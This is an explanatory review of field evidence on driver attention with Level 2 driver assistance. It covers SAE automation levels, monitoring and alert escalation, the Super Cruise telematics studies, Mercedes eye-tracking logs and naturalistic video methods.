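# Do drivers stay attentive when driver assistance is engaged? The field evidence on Level 2 automation

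## What Level 2 driver assistance asks of the driver

Level 2 driver assistance, which researchers also call partial automation, controls a car's speed and steering together for sustained periods while the driver supervises throughout. Carmakers sell it under brand names such as Super Cruise and Pilot Assist, mainly for highway driving. More than half of 2023 models offered it, according to *Ford’s BlueCruise Remains CR’s Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*, a comparison by the American product-testing organization Consumer Reports. The driver has to watch the road and step in when the car gets something wrong. Whether drivers do so in daily use is an empirical question, and it matters because the case for selling these systems assumes that they do.

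Level 2 driver assistance combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering. ACC uses a radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, then brakes or accelerates to keep a set gap. Lane centering does the steering. A forward camera detects the lane markings, and a motor in the steering makes continual small corrections to keep the car in the middle of its lane. (Lane keeping assistance, a different feature, steers only when the car is about to drift out of its lane.) With both ACC and lane centering running, a car can follow its lane and the traffic in it for miles without any input from the driver.

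Driver assistance systems sometimes encounter situations they can't handle. Consumer Reports gives road construction and emergency vehicles as examples. Tesla's software attempts far more than staying in its lane and keeping its distance from the car ahead, including turns and traffic lights. But Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, lists narrow roads with oncoming cars, construction zones and complex intersections among the places where the driver may have to intervene. Tesla adds that, in rare cases, the car may not slow or stop properly for a stop sign or a traffic light.

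### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The level numbers come from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards for vehicles. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines driving to include "object and event detection and response", which means noticing hazards such as a stalled truck or a cyclist and responding to them. At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed, while the driver remains responsible for detecting and responding. The driver also decides whether conditions suit the system, supervises it, and takes back the whole task immediately whenever necessary. SAE gives the driver this role because a Level 2 feature can recognize only some events, so somebody has to catch the rest. SAE's chart for the general public, in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), reads, "You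 must constantly supervise these support features."

At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task under limited conditions, such as slow stop-and-go traffic on a freeway. The person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise, but must stay ready to respond to a request to intervene, which the system must issue early enough for them to respond. At Level 4, the system needs no human backup within its limits. In SAE's example, a person sleeps through the end of the freeway section, and the car then brings itself to a safe state.

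| | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Backup when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | System | Driver | Driver, at once and perhaps without warning |
| Level 3 | System | System | Person in the seat, normally after a request to intervene |
| Level 4 | System | System | System |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for attention because Level 3 systems are designed to notify users when they need to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no warning, since a system cannot warn about a hazard it has failed to detect.

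SAE's levels describe how a manufacturer intends people to use a feature. A driver who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver", in SAE's wording, even while neglecting that role. The manufacturer determines the level, and SAE notes that observation alone is not enough to determine it. A Level 2 classification therefore specifies what drivers are expected to do, but is not evidence that they do it.

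### Hands-on and hands-free systems

Makers of Level 2 systems disagree about hands. A hands-on system requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel, or at least to touch it regularly. A hands-free system lets the driver take both hands off but still requires eyes on the road. Five products come up again and again in the research and the news:

- General Motors' Super Cruise is hands-free on mapped roads, at first only divided highways and now some secondary roads too, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026).
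- Ford's BlueCruise is hands-free on pre-mapped stretches of motorway, where, as Ford's Cunningham (2024), in *BlueCruise*, explained, it adds a driver-facing camera to ordinary ACC and lane centering.
- Tesla's Autopilot is a hands-on pairing of ACC and lane centering that Tesla dropped as standard equipment on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026, as reported in Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026).
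- Tesla's supervised self-driving system, which also handles city streets, is still Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States but has been Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.
- Volvo's Pilot Assist, a name still current on the EX60 in Volvo Cars' *Pilot Assist*, helps with speed and steering while the driver's hands stay on the wheel.

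The European renaming followed an objection from Germany's Transport Ministry. Lambert reports that the ministry considered the old name misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task and the driver must always pay attention.

Tesla's supervised system is hard to classify as hands-on or hands-free, but in practice it is close to hands-free. The technology site TechSpot reports that earlier versions required periodic input at the steering wheel, while the current one relies on an interior camera. According to Tesla, the car now prompts the driver to apply a slight turning force to the wheel when the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms.

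The driver still has to watch the road, even though GM and Ford customers have each covered a billion miles or more with these systems. Dnistran reported the Ford figure in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford's second-generation BlueCruise, due in 2027, will take interchanges and merges by itself but will still require the driver to watch, according to Levin in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. GM plans an "eyes-off" version of Super Cruise for 2028, which would make the car responsible for watching the road.

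### What a car can measure

A driver monitoring system uses sensors to infer whether the driver is paying attention. The cheapest approach measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. It may miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, yet it registers a quick tug from a driver who is reading a message. Capacitive sensors in the rim detect touch instead, so they register a still hand, even if the driver is reading. Other systems point an infrared camera at the driver. Software estimates where the head or eyes are pointing and starts a timer when that direction leaves the road.

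How long a driver can look away or keep their hands off the wheel before getting a warning depends heavily on the car's sensor and timer. In tests in 2022 and 2023, Consumer Reports found that BlueCruise gave a warning after the driver had looked away for about five seconds. Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's system ran for about 30 seconds with no hands on the wheel before the first audible alert. Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist 2 allowed two minutes and 15 seconds, or nearly two and a half miles at 65 miles per hour. These timings are dated because makers revise their software, but they show that Level 2 systems can differ widely in how closely they supervise the driver.

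"Attention" can mean having hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or mind on the task, and a driver can do one without the others. A car can measure hand contact fairly directly, and a camera can estimate where the driver is looking. No production car measures whether the driver is taking in the traffic and thinking about what might happen next. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), states that nothing on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a vehicle can at best infer engagement from behavior. A driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, or stare straight ahead while thinking about work, and a camera will register the second driver as attentive. Researchers who watch video of drivers face the same limit, so a finding that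 drivers kept their eyes on the road does not establish that they were ready to act.

### From reminder to lockout

If the driver looks down at a phone, or lets go of the wheel in a hands-on car, the monitoring system gives an attention reminder after some seconds, often a silent message or icon on the display. If the driver does not respond, the alerts escalate to brighter or faster-flashing visuals, then sound, and in some cars vibration. Mueller and colleagues explain that designers start with mild alerts to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into a swerve. Designers add sound and vibration because a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a visual message.

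The system then issues a takeover request, an alert that tells the driver to take control of the steering. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a crawl or a standstill, usually with lane centering still active to keep it in its lane, and some cars place an emergency call. Once the driver resumes control, some systems impose a lockout that prevents the driver from switching the assistance back on, usually for the rest of the drive.

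The 2020 Tesla Model 3s in the study by Mueller and colleagues used a shorter version of this sequence, based only on steering torque. First, a small icon of grey hands on a wheel appeared with a flashing blue light. Next, the hands turned red and a short tone sounded, followed by two tones. In the last phase, a continuous tone sounded as the car slowed, and the car displayed a message to steer manually because Autosteer, Tesla's lane centering, was unavailable for the rest of the drive. The software could also skip early phases.

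Regulators now set some rules for monitoring, but brands still differ in how they monitor drivers and when they lock them out. Tesla suspends Autosteer and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for a week after five lockouts, which it calls "strikeouts," but removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, found that Volvo's EX30 does not lock the driver out after repeated warnings, and judged that its system for sensing hands on the wheel is not robust. The car does have a separate system that detects fatigue and several types of distraction.

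The literature uses "disengagement" in two nearly opposite ways. Driver disengagement means that the driver stops supervising, by looking away, doing something else, letting go of the wheel where the system forbids it, or falling asleep. System disengagement means that the automation switches off, which may happen because the driver brakes or because something has blocked a camera. A driver who brakes early for a merging truck causes a system disengagement by paying attention, and Tesla tells owners that it expects such interventions and does not count them as improper use. A lockout involves both kinds of disengagement. A raw count of system disengagements is therefore a poor measure of attention unless the log also records who ended the automation and why.

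### Why supervision is hard

Psychologists had reasons to doubt human supervisors long before Level 2 cars existed. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. He had volunteers watch a plain dial for two hours. Its pointer moved one step every second but occasionally, at irregular intervals, jumped two, and the volunteers had to report these double jumps. Their detection rate dropped within the first half hour and did not recover. Psychologists call this decline in detection during a monotonous watch the vigilance decrement.

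Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained what this meant for automated plants and cockpits in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Engineers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the machine and take over whenever it fails. Monitoring is a vigilance task, which people do badly. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, which an operator who has only been watching may lack. The irony most relevant to cars is that the more reliable the automation is, the less practice its supervisors get and the more abnormal the situation is when they have to take over.

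How far this applies to highway driving is less certain. Mackworth's volunteers had only a pointer to look at, whereas a driver has traffic and scenery to look at and a strong motive to avoid a crash. The theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Drivers also choose to do other things, a simpler mechanism that doesn't involve lapses of attention. Pnina Gershon of MIT told Consumer Reports that automation aims to free up a driver's resources, and that drivers, unsurprisingly, use them for things other than driving. An alert may change the mind of a driver who picks up a phone because the car seems to be driving well enough, though it would not cure boredom.

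### The two-second glance and the odds ratio

Much of the research counts long off-road glances, which are single looks away from the road that last more than two seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 190 feet in that time. The threshold comes mainly from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put cameras and sensors in 100 cars around Washington, D.C., for about a year. In a 2006 analysis, Sheila Klauer and colleagues compared the seconds around crashes and near-crashes with samples of ordinary driving. Looking away for a total of more than two seconds within a six-second window about doubled the odds of a crash or near-crash. In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration included a two-second limit for individual glances in its voluntary guidelines for dashboard devices.

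Two seconds is a convention with decent evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from people driving manually, so it doesn't show whether a long glance is more or less dangerous with Level 2 engaged. It might be less dangerous because the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, or more dangerous if the driver has lost track of the traffic and needs longer to react.

Klauer's result was an odds ratio, as are many results on Level 2. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. If drivers held a phone in 100 of 1,000 video clips with Level 2 on, and in 50 of 1,000 clips of manual driving, the odds would be 100 to 900, or 0.111, with the system on and 50 to 950, or 0.053, without it. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

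In that example, phone use is also twice as common with the system on, so the odds ratio nearly matches the everyday meaning of "twice as likely". The two differ more when the behavior is frequent. Suppose drivers did some secondary task (anything that is not driving, such as eating or handling a phone) in 600 of the 1,000 Level 2 clips and 400 of the 1,000 manual ones. The odds would be 1.5 and 0.67, giving an odds ratio of 2.25, although the behavior was only 1.5 times as common. Secondary tasks are frequent in ordinary driving, so an odds ratio can make the change in them seem larger than it is.

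## Vehicle logs from thousands of customers' cars

A telematics study uses data that customers' cars send over the air, usually without video. Researchers don't have to recruit volunteers or fit cameras, so they can follow thousands of cars at modest cost and catch events too rare to turn up in a small sample. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (2018), a report on automatic braking for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also lists drivers' use of their own vehicles as a strength.

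For Level 2 driver assistance, the main evidence from customers' vehicle logs comes from two studies of Super Cruise by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and GM, partly funded by NHTSA. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data* (Study 1) followed 2,642 Cadillac CT6 sedans from February 2020 to April 2021. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (Study 2) covers ten months of data from 5,829 newer vehicles, but it is only a set of slides, with much less detail on method. GM supplied the data and several of the authors, so it had a stake in the results, though not all of the results favor Super Cruise.

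| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,642 (model years 2018–2019) | 5,829 (model year 2021) |
| Period | 14 months | 10 months |
| Miles with Super Cruise engaged | 1.72 million | 2.82 million |
| Separate engagements | 304,376 | 422,459 |
| Engagements with an attention reminder | 47% | 49% |
| Reminders that drivers resolved without escalation | 91% | 90% |
| Stops in lane | 6 | 19 |

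Super Cruise monitors the driver with a camera and shows its status on a light bar in the steering wheel. The bar flashes green to remind the driver to pay attention and red to request a takeover. In Study 1, the cars transmitted these changes of state, along with hard braking and GPS position. They did not transmit video, sound or distances to other vehicles, and the researchers did not know who was driving. The researchers used maps, weather reports and census boundaries to determine whether a given stretch of road was curved, wet or urban.

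### When drivers switch it on

Owners used Super Cruise in short bursts. The median engagement in Study 1 lasted 2.6 minutes, and only 15% lasted longer than 9.4 minutes. Drivers often switched it back on quickly, with a median gap of 49 seconds between engagements on the same trip. In 57% of engagements, the driver steered for a few seconds at least once, for example to change lanes, which these cars could not do by themselves.

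A driver who steers, re-engages the system and answers alerts every few minutes gets interruptions that Mackworth's volunteers lacked during their two-hour watch. But some owners relied on the system much more. Of the 1,838 cars whose drivers used Super Cruise at all, 265 had it on for more than half of their motorway miles.

Drivers also chose easy conditions. In Study 1, 73% of engaged driving came from engagements in free-flowing traffic, defined as the car never falling more than 5 mph below the speed limit. Most of those data come from the first year of the pandemic, when American roads were often unusually empty. In Study 2, the odds of engaging Super Cruise were about twice as high outside cities as inside them, and 1.67 times as high at night as by day. Drivers were less likely to engage assistance in rain or heavy traffic. Drivers in Study 1 were similarly selective about using plain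 ACC.

The night effect may not extend to other cars. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, an analysis of 47 vehicles from a Virginia Tech study, found no sizeable difference between the times of day when drivers used Level 2 and when they drove in general.

Owners deserve some credit for using Super Cruise selectively, since the manual warns against using it in complex or uncertain conditions. But their choices complicate every comparison in these studies. Miles with Super Cruise on are, on average, easier than miles with it off, so a raw comparison would make the system look better than it is. Drivers supervising the system on an empty road at night also have very little to look at.

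### How often the car reminds the driver

The monitoring system issued at least one attention reminder in 47% of engagements in Study 1 and 49% in Study 2. Drivers usually reacted to the green light, and they resolved nine in ten reminders before the system escalated to a takeover request.

The abstract of the Study 1 paper, by LeBlanc and colleagues, gives 57% as the share of engagements with a reminder. In the body of the paper that share is 47%, and 57% is the share in which the driver overrode the steering. *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation*, an earlier set of slides by LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), contains the same error, with 47% on the detailed slide and 57% on the summary slide. The lower figure is almost certainly right, and it is close to Study 2's 49%.

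The paper makes a second error when it gives 8,178 miles as the median distance that vehicles traveled with Super Cruise engaged. At least half of the 1,838 cars that used the system, or 919 cars, would then have driven that far with it engaged, for a total of at least 7.5 million miles. But the whole fleet drove only 1.72 million miles with it engaged. The 8,178 figure is probably the median total distance per car, since 24 million miles across 2,642 cars averages about 9,100.

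The cars that used Super Cruise averaged about 940 engaged miles, or 14 hours, over 14 months, so most of the evidence in Study 1 concerns fairly light users. The mistaken figure of 8,178 engaged miles would imply that these drivers were very experienced with the system.

The 47% does not reveal how many reminders there were, because one engagement can bring several. Other numbers in Study 1 allow a rough estimate. Super Cruise issued a takeover request every 8.8 minutes of engaged driving, which makes about 174,000 requests over 25,489 hours. About 24% of requests, or 42,000, followed an attention reminder. If those were the 9% of reminders that drivers failed to resolve, the cars issued about 460,000 reminders in total, or one every three to four minutes. (The 24% comes from motorway driving with good location data, so the estimate assumes that other engaged driving was similar.)

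### Takeover requests, lockouts and stops in lane

A takeover request does not mean that the driver had looked away. In Study 1, LeBlanc and colleagues sorted 137,548 requests by cause:

- 58% came when the system reached a limit, such as missing lane markings or the end of the mapped road.
- 24% followed an attention reminder.
- 12% came while the driver was already steering, for instance onto an exit ramp.
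- 4% came when the driver switched the system off, for instance by braking, without taking over the steering.
- 2% came from a system fault.

Takeover requests due to the system's own limits thus outnumbered attention-related ones by more than two to one. Counting every request as a lapse by the driver would overstate inattention about fourfold.

Drivers generally took the wheel within a few seconds of a takeover request. They took about 2.7 seconds on average when the request followed an attention reminder, about 2.8 seconds when the system had reached a limit, and 1.7 to 1.8 seconds when they had started the handover themselves by steering or braking. These values are rough, because the cars logged their state only once a second and every request lasts at least a second by design. The difference still makes sense, since drivers can anticipate a handover they start themselves.

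In Study 1, attention showed no sign of fading as a trip went on. The rate of reminders did not rise with trip length, and drivers took the wheel about 0.2 seconds sooner 56 minutes into a trip than 15 minutes into it. This evidence against a vigilance decrement is not strong, because most engagements were too short for one to develop, and a driver whose mind has wandered can still face forward and avoid a reminder.

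For Study 2, LeBlanc and colleagues report how many times each stage of escalation occurred over 2.82 million engaged miles, which gives a rate for each stage.

| Stage | Number of events | Engaged miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | 248,883 | 11 |
| Further escalation, with lockout | About 5,200 (2.1% of requests) | 540 |
| Stop in lane | 19 | 149,000 |

At 65 mph, those rates amount to a takeover request about every ten minutes and a lockout about every eight hours. The roughly 4,200 cars in Study 2 that used Super Cruise averaged about 1.2 lockouts each in ten months, although some may have had many and others none. In Study 1, 32% of the cars that used Super Cruise had at least one lockout in 14 months.

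That is a high share for a fleet that averaged an hour of use a month. A lockout is also a better sign of trouble than a reminder, because it means the car did not detect the driver taking the wheel despite a flashing red light. But the car can miss hands that are on the wheel. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, a service note covering 2021 and 2022 models, explains that the steering wheel senses hands only in certain zones. On the front of the rim, these are at about ten, two, five and seven o'clock. If the driver holds the wheel somewhere else, the red alert may continue and the car may keep coasting. Some of the lockouts in Study 2 may therefore have happened to drivers who were watching the road with their hands on the wheel.

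If the driver still does not take control, Super Cruise stops the car in its lane. This happened six times in Study 1. In four cases the car had been moving at less than 14 mph in the preceding minute, which suggests stop-and-go traffic. In the other two it had been doing more than 60 mph. All six cars then drove on for at least three miles. The logs do not show why the drivers failed to take over. They may have been asleep, ill, distracted or experimenting with the system, or they may have tried to take over without the car detecting it.

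Fifteen of the 19 stops in Study 2 followed a takeover request at less than 25 mph, and none followed a request at 45 mph or more. Study 2's overall rate of stops was about twice that of Study 1, which had one stop per 287,000 miles, but with so few stops the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Hard braking

Fleets of this size are too small for a study of crashes; neither study recorded an automatic crash notification with Super Cruise engaged. The researchers instead used hard braking as a surrogate safety measure, a frequent event that stands in for rare crashes. They set the threshold at a deceleration of 2.6 meters per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop and would bring a car from 65 mph to a stop in about 11 seconds.

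Drivers prefer to use Super Cruise in easy conditions, so both studies compared each stretch of Super Cruise driving with passes over the same road at a similar time of day when either the driver or adaptive cruise control (ACC) controlled the speed. In Study 1, the odds of hard braking with Super Cruise engaged were 0.58 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.76). In Study 2, which had far more data (105,748 matched passes), hard braking was 37% less frequent with Super Cruise in typical traffic, but only 22% less frequent when traffic flowed freely for just half of the stretch.

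The result favors the system but provides little evidence about how well drivers supervise it. ACC alone had almost the same effect. In the comparison sedans without Super Cruise, the odds of hard braking with ACC on were 0.60 times those in manual driving. ACC keeps a steady gap, which prevents some hard braking wherever the driver is looking. In Study 2, drivers also changed lanes 54% to 75% less often with Super Cruise engaged, which gave them fewer occasions to brake.

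The comparison also leaves out braking after an engagement ends, as LeBlanc and colleagues note. A driver who brakes hard for a hazard ends the engagement, so some of the braking most relevant to safety may be missing from the Super Cruise side of the comparison, while the same braking in a manual pass would count.

For Study 1, the researchers also examined the five seconds after Super Cruise switched off. They paired each switch-off with earlier or later passes by the same car over the same road, and marked the same spot on those passes as a "phantom" disengagement. They then compared how often the car exceeded various braking levels after real and phantom disengagements. Drivers often switch the system off because they are about to slow down, so some extra braking is normal. To account for this, the researchers divided each odds ratio by the odds ratio for mild braking (1.0 meter per second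 squared). A normalized value of 1 at the hard-braking threshold means that hard braking increased no more than mild braking did.

The unfavorable result concerns takeover requests that were unrelated to an attention reminder and did not precede an exit. For these requests, the normalized odds ratio rose with the severity of braking, from 1.22 at 1.5 meters per second squared to 1.56 at 2.0 and 2.21 at 2.6. This means that these handovers came with more hard braking relative to mild braking than is normal on the same stretch of road, but not necessarily that hard braking was 2.21 times as common as in ordinary driving.

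The corresponding figure after takeover requests that followed an attention reminder was 0.70, so there was no such excess. Drivers the system had judged inattentive did not typically brake hard. That is mildly reassuring, but it may only mean that the road ahead was usually clear when they looked away.

LeBlanc and colleagues could not explain the 2.21, because their data did not distinguish braking by the driver from braking by the car. A sudden request may startle drivers into braking. Or something like a construction zone may both confuse the lane camera and slow traffic, in which case the driver is reacting sensibly.

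In a study with video, Mulhall, Lenné and colleagues grouped hundreds of Super Cruise and Autopilot takeovers by how the car moved afterward. Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Matters* (2026), a summary of that work, links braking takeovers at highway speed to upcoming exits and to slowdowns drivers could foresee. Takeovers with acceleration or a swerve mostly followed unwanted actions by the system, such as strong braking behind a slow car. Planned slowing and unwanted system actions could therefore both plausibly cause hard braking around a handover. The Michigan team planned to investigate further in Study 2, but the slides from that study contain no result on the question.

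### What logs without video hide

Each reminder in the log depends on the software's assessment of the driver, which nobody can check afterward. Some reminders are false. LeBlanc and colleagues acknowledge that the green light could also flash when the system had low confidence in its tracking of the driver's head or eyes. A driver who was watching the road the whole time would then be recorded as inattentive, and as having "resolved" the problem when the tracking recovered.

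The camera also misses lapses. A driver can look away from the road for two or three seconds and look back before any reminder is due, so the lapse never appears in the log. According to GM TechLink, the system tracks the driver's head position, so a driver who lowers only their eyes may be harder to detect. Missed lapses make drivers look more attentive than they are, false reminders have the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the logs which effect is larger.

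The most serious gap is that neither study measured how often the same drivers looked away for as long in manual driving, because Super Cruise issues attention reminders only while it is engaged. Study 1 included 1,196 similar Cadillacs without Super Cruise, but they provided data on braking and speed, not attention. A reminder in 47% of engagements might therefore represent a sharp decline in attention from manual driving or no decline at all. The studies show that lapses, as the camera defines them, are common with Level 2 on and that drivers usually correct them when prompted, but they cannot show that Level 2 causes the lapses.

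The logs are also grouped by car, so if a couple shares a Cadillac, one of them may account for every lockout. Without ages or other details about drivers, the researchers could not say whether a small group of them caused most of the escalations.

A camera that faces the road supplies only some of the information missing from vehicle logs. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers of 22 makes of car, with logs and forward video for the ten seconds before and after each one. Many of these drivers were enthusiasts who had fitted a device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program. The researchers wrote rules to separate planned takeovers, such as a driver preparing to turn, from those forced by a hazard or a system limit. The rules agreed 84% of the time with four experts who checked 500 of the clips with the help of the video, so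 logs can usually be used to tell whether a takeover was planned or forced.

Wang and colleagues also picked out 285 takeovers in which the car was dangerously close to the vehicle ahead or closing on it fast. An AI model that examined the video found that in 59.3% of these, a warning sign was visible at least three seconds before the driver acted. The camera pointed at the road, so the video doesn't show whether the driver was looking at a phone or had seen the hazard and was waiting for the car to respond.

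### Twenty-seven drivers of a pre-production system

Drivers who hear a reminder every few minutes may habituate and learn to ignore it. Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*, looked for this in 27 drivers aged 21 to 75 who used a Level 2 system not yet on sale. Over 14 months, the drivers covered 354,768 miles with the system engaged, on 5,913 trips. They responded quickly and reliably to attention reminders and takeover alerts, and the researchers found no evidence of habituation.

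Drivers in this study averaged about 13,100 engaged miles, 14 times the average for cars that used Super Cruise in Study 1. If alerts become less effective within a year of heavy use, the study had a fair chance of detecting it.

But the sample was only 27 people, and drivers of a pre-production car may well be more careful than ordinary customers. The finding also covers only what drivers did after an alert, not how often they needed one. A driver can respond to every alert within a second and then look away again, and some Autopilot users learn the timing of the alerts.

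GM appears to have been involved in this research too. The slides for Study 2 list Yi Glaser as a GM employee, and the "C. Green" among the other authors is probably Charles A. Green, whom *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) lists under General Motors. A favorable finding about an alert system is more convincing when the researchers have no connection to a company that sells one.

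### Mercedes logs with eye tracking

Logs from Mercedes-Benz cars include a manual-driving baseline, which the Super Cruise studies lack. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) combined records of taps on the central touchscreen with eye-tracking data. A production camera behind the steering wheel logged which area the driver was looking at but stored no video. It tracked drivers the same way in manual driving, with ACC alone and with Level 2.

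The data came from more than 100 cars in Mercedes's internal test fleet between October 2021 and January 2022. *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* (Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang, 2023) reports that the fleet consisted of five models and that most trips took place in Germany.

The researchers divided screen use into sequences, each ending after ten seconds without a touch. They discarded sequences with a passenger in the car, because the passenger might have been the one using the screen, and those in which the level of automation changed. This left 8,655 sequences in manual driving, 770 with ACC and 714 with Level 2.

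The average glance at the screen was 12% longer with ACC than in manual driving and 20% longer with Level 2. The odds that a sequence included a long off-road glance were 2.7 times as high with ACC and 3.6 times as high with Level 2. Ebel and colleagues describe the Level 2 result as a 263% increase in the probability of a long glance, but it is an increase in the odds, which rose by much more than the probability because long glances are common during touchscreen use. Converted to probabilities, their model's estimates are that about 28% of sequences included a long glance in manual driving, 52% with ACC and 59% with Level 2.

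Long glances were about twice as likely with Level 2 as in manual driving. Most of that increase appeared with ACC alone, which does not steer the car. The further increase from ACC to Level 2 was small and only just statistically significant.

Drivers took shorter glances at higher speeds and on curves, but they were less cautious with Level 2 in at least one demanding situation. On curves at more than 100 km/h (62 mph), the average glance was 47% longer with Level 2 than with ACC alone, although some conditions in the study included only 30 to 50 sequences.

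Drivers who used the screen with Level 2 on were also more likely to use the parts that require the most looking. The odds that a sequence involved the map were 2.3 times those in manual driving, while the odds for simple buttons did not change. These figures cover only what drivers did once they were using the screen, so they do not show whether drivers turned to it more often per mile.

The drivers were Mercedes employees with a special license for driving prototypes, and some were on test drives. Ebel and colleagues argue that these drivers have the same reasons to use the screen as anyone else and that their glances resemble those in other studies, but concede that familiarity with the technology could change their behavior in either direction. The data don't include traffic conditions, so part of the difference may be because drivers switch on Level 2 when the road is quiet, as Super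 Cruise owners do.

Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, analyzed a larger set of 27,676 sequences from the same source, from the following year, and again found longer glances with lane centering on. They proposed an explanation based on a simulated driver who splits attention between the road and a search task on the screen. While looking at the screen, the simulated driver becomes less certain of the car's position in the lane, and looks back once the risk of drifting outweighs the benefit of continuing the search. Lane centering makes drifting less likely, so the risk grows more slowly and the glance lasts longer. They tuned the model on a driving-simulator experiment, and its predictions then closely matched the real drivers' glances across three ranges of speed, with and without lane centering.

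If this account is right, drivers who look away for longer are making a trade-off, much as Gershon suggested, rather than failing to stay vigilant. However, the simulated driver is penalized only for leaving the road or straying too far from the speed limit. When the car is steering itself, looking away for longer is reasonable for those risks, but not for the hazards that a Level 2 driver is there to catch, because lane centering does nothing to reduce them.

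### Newer cars and bigger totals

The cars in both Super Cruise studies are now at least five model years old, and the system has since changed. The slides for Study 2 include plans for a Study 3 of 10,000 vehicles from model year 2025. These can change lanes automatically and use Super Cruise on undivided roads, where oncoming traffic makes a lapse more dangerous. No results from Study 3 appear to have been reported by early December 2026. In May, UMTRI (2026) announced the Michigan team's latest work with GM. It matched about 12 million GM vehicles to police crash reports, but it evaluates crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking.

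Manufacturers publish much larger and more recent totals. GM (2026) reported that Super Cruise customers had driven a billion hands-free miles, nearly half of them in the year to April. More than half of Super Cruise drivers used it every week. GM put average hands-free time at about 24 minutes per trip, although its totals of 7.1 million hours and 28.7 million trips work out to about 15 minutes.

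Ford's figures are of the same kind. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Says Hands-Free Driving Is Up 88%*, F-150 pickup drivers alone covered 118 million miles with BlueCruise in 2025. More than 60% of BlueCruise trips lasted less than 20 minutes, and 1.6 million lasted more than an hour.

These numbers show that people like the systems and use them often, which makes it more important to know whether they pay attention. But the numbers don't measure attention, and neither company's announcement includes the number of reminders, takeover requests or lockouts. At the rates in Study 2, half a billion miles a year would bring roughly 900,000 lockouts and more than 3,000 stops in lane. The true figures could be much lower or higher, since both the cars and their drivers have changed. GM could presumably report them, because the cars in Studies 1 and 2 were already sending it the data.

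## In-car video: where drivers look and what they do

Unlike vehicle logs, a camera pointed at the driver shows what the driver is doing, whether Level 2 is on or off. The video studies still disagree. One research program at MIT produced both a very reassuring result on Tesla's Autopilot and a worrying one. Virginia Tech's study for NHTSA found no increase in secondary tasks with Level 2 on, but later Virginia Tech work did find an increase. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which drivers the researchers filmed and which seconds of driving they examined.

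### How footage becomes data

A naturalistic driving study records people's ordinary driving, with no experimenter in the car. Researchers fit the car with several small cameras and a recorder that also stores speed, braking, GPS position and the state of the automation. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) filmed the road ahead and behind, the driver's face, the hands and lap, the footwell and the instrument cluster.

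Researchers sample short clips of this footage because there is too much to watch in full. MIT's archive, for example, already held 2.2 billion frames of drivers' faces when *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) described it. Trained coders step through each clip and record where the driver is looking at each moment, choosing from categories such as forward, left mirror, instrument panel, phone or passenger. They also note secondary tasks, hand position, weather and traffic. Consecutive frames in which the driver looks at the same place count as one glance.

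These categories are coarse. Naturalistic studies normally lack eye tracking, as *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out. A coder can tell whether the driver is looking at a phone or through the windshield, but not whether the driver is watching the brake lights ahead or a billboard.

Coders also make mistakes. For an older MIT road study, two people coded the data independently, then resolved their disagreements. For the Autopilot clips, one person coded each video and the team checked reliability, according to *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild* (2020). Virginia Tech limited its coders to six-hour shifts because their attention, too, declines over hours of watching video.

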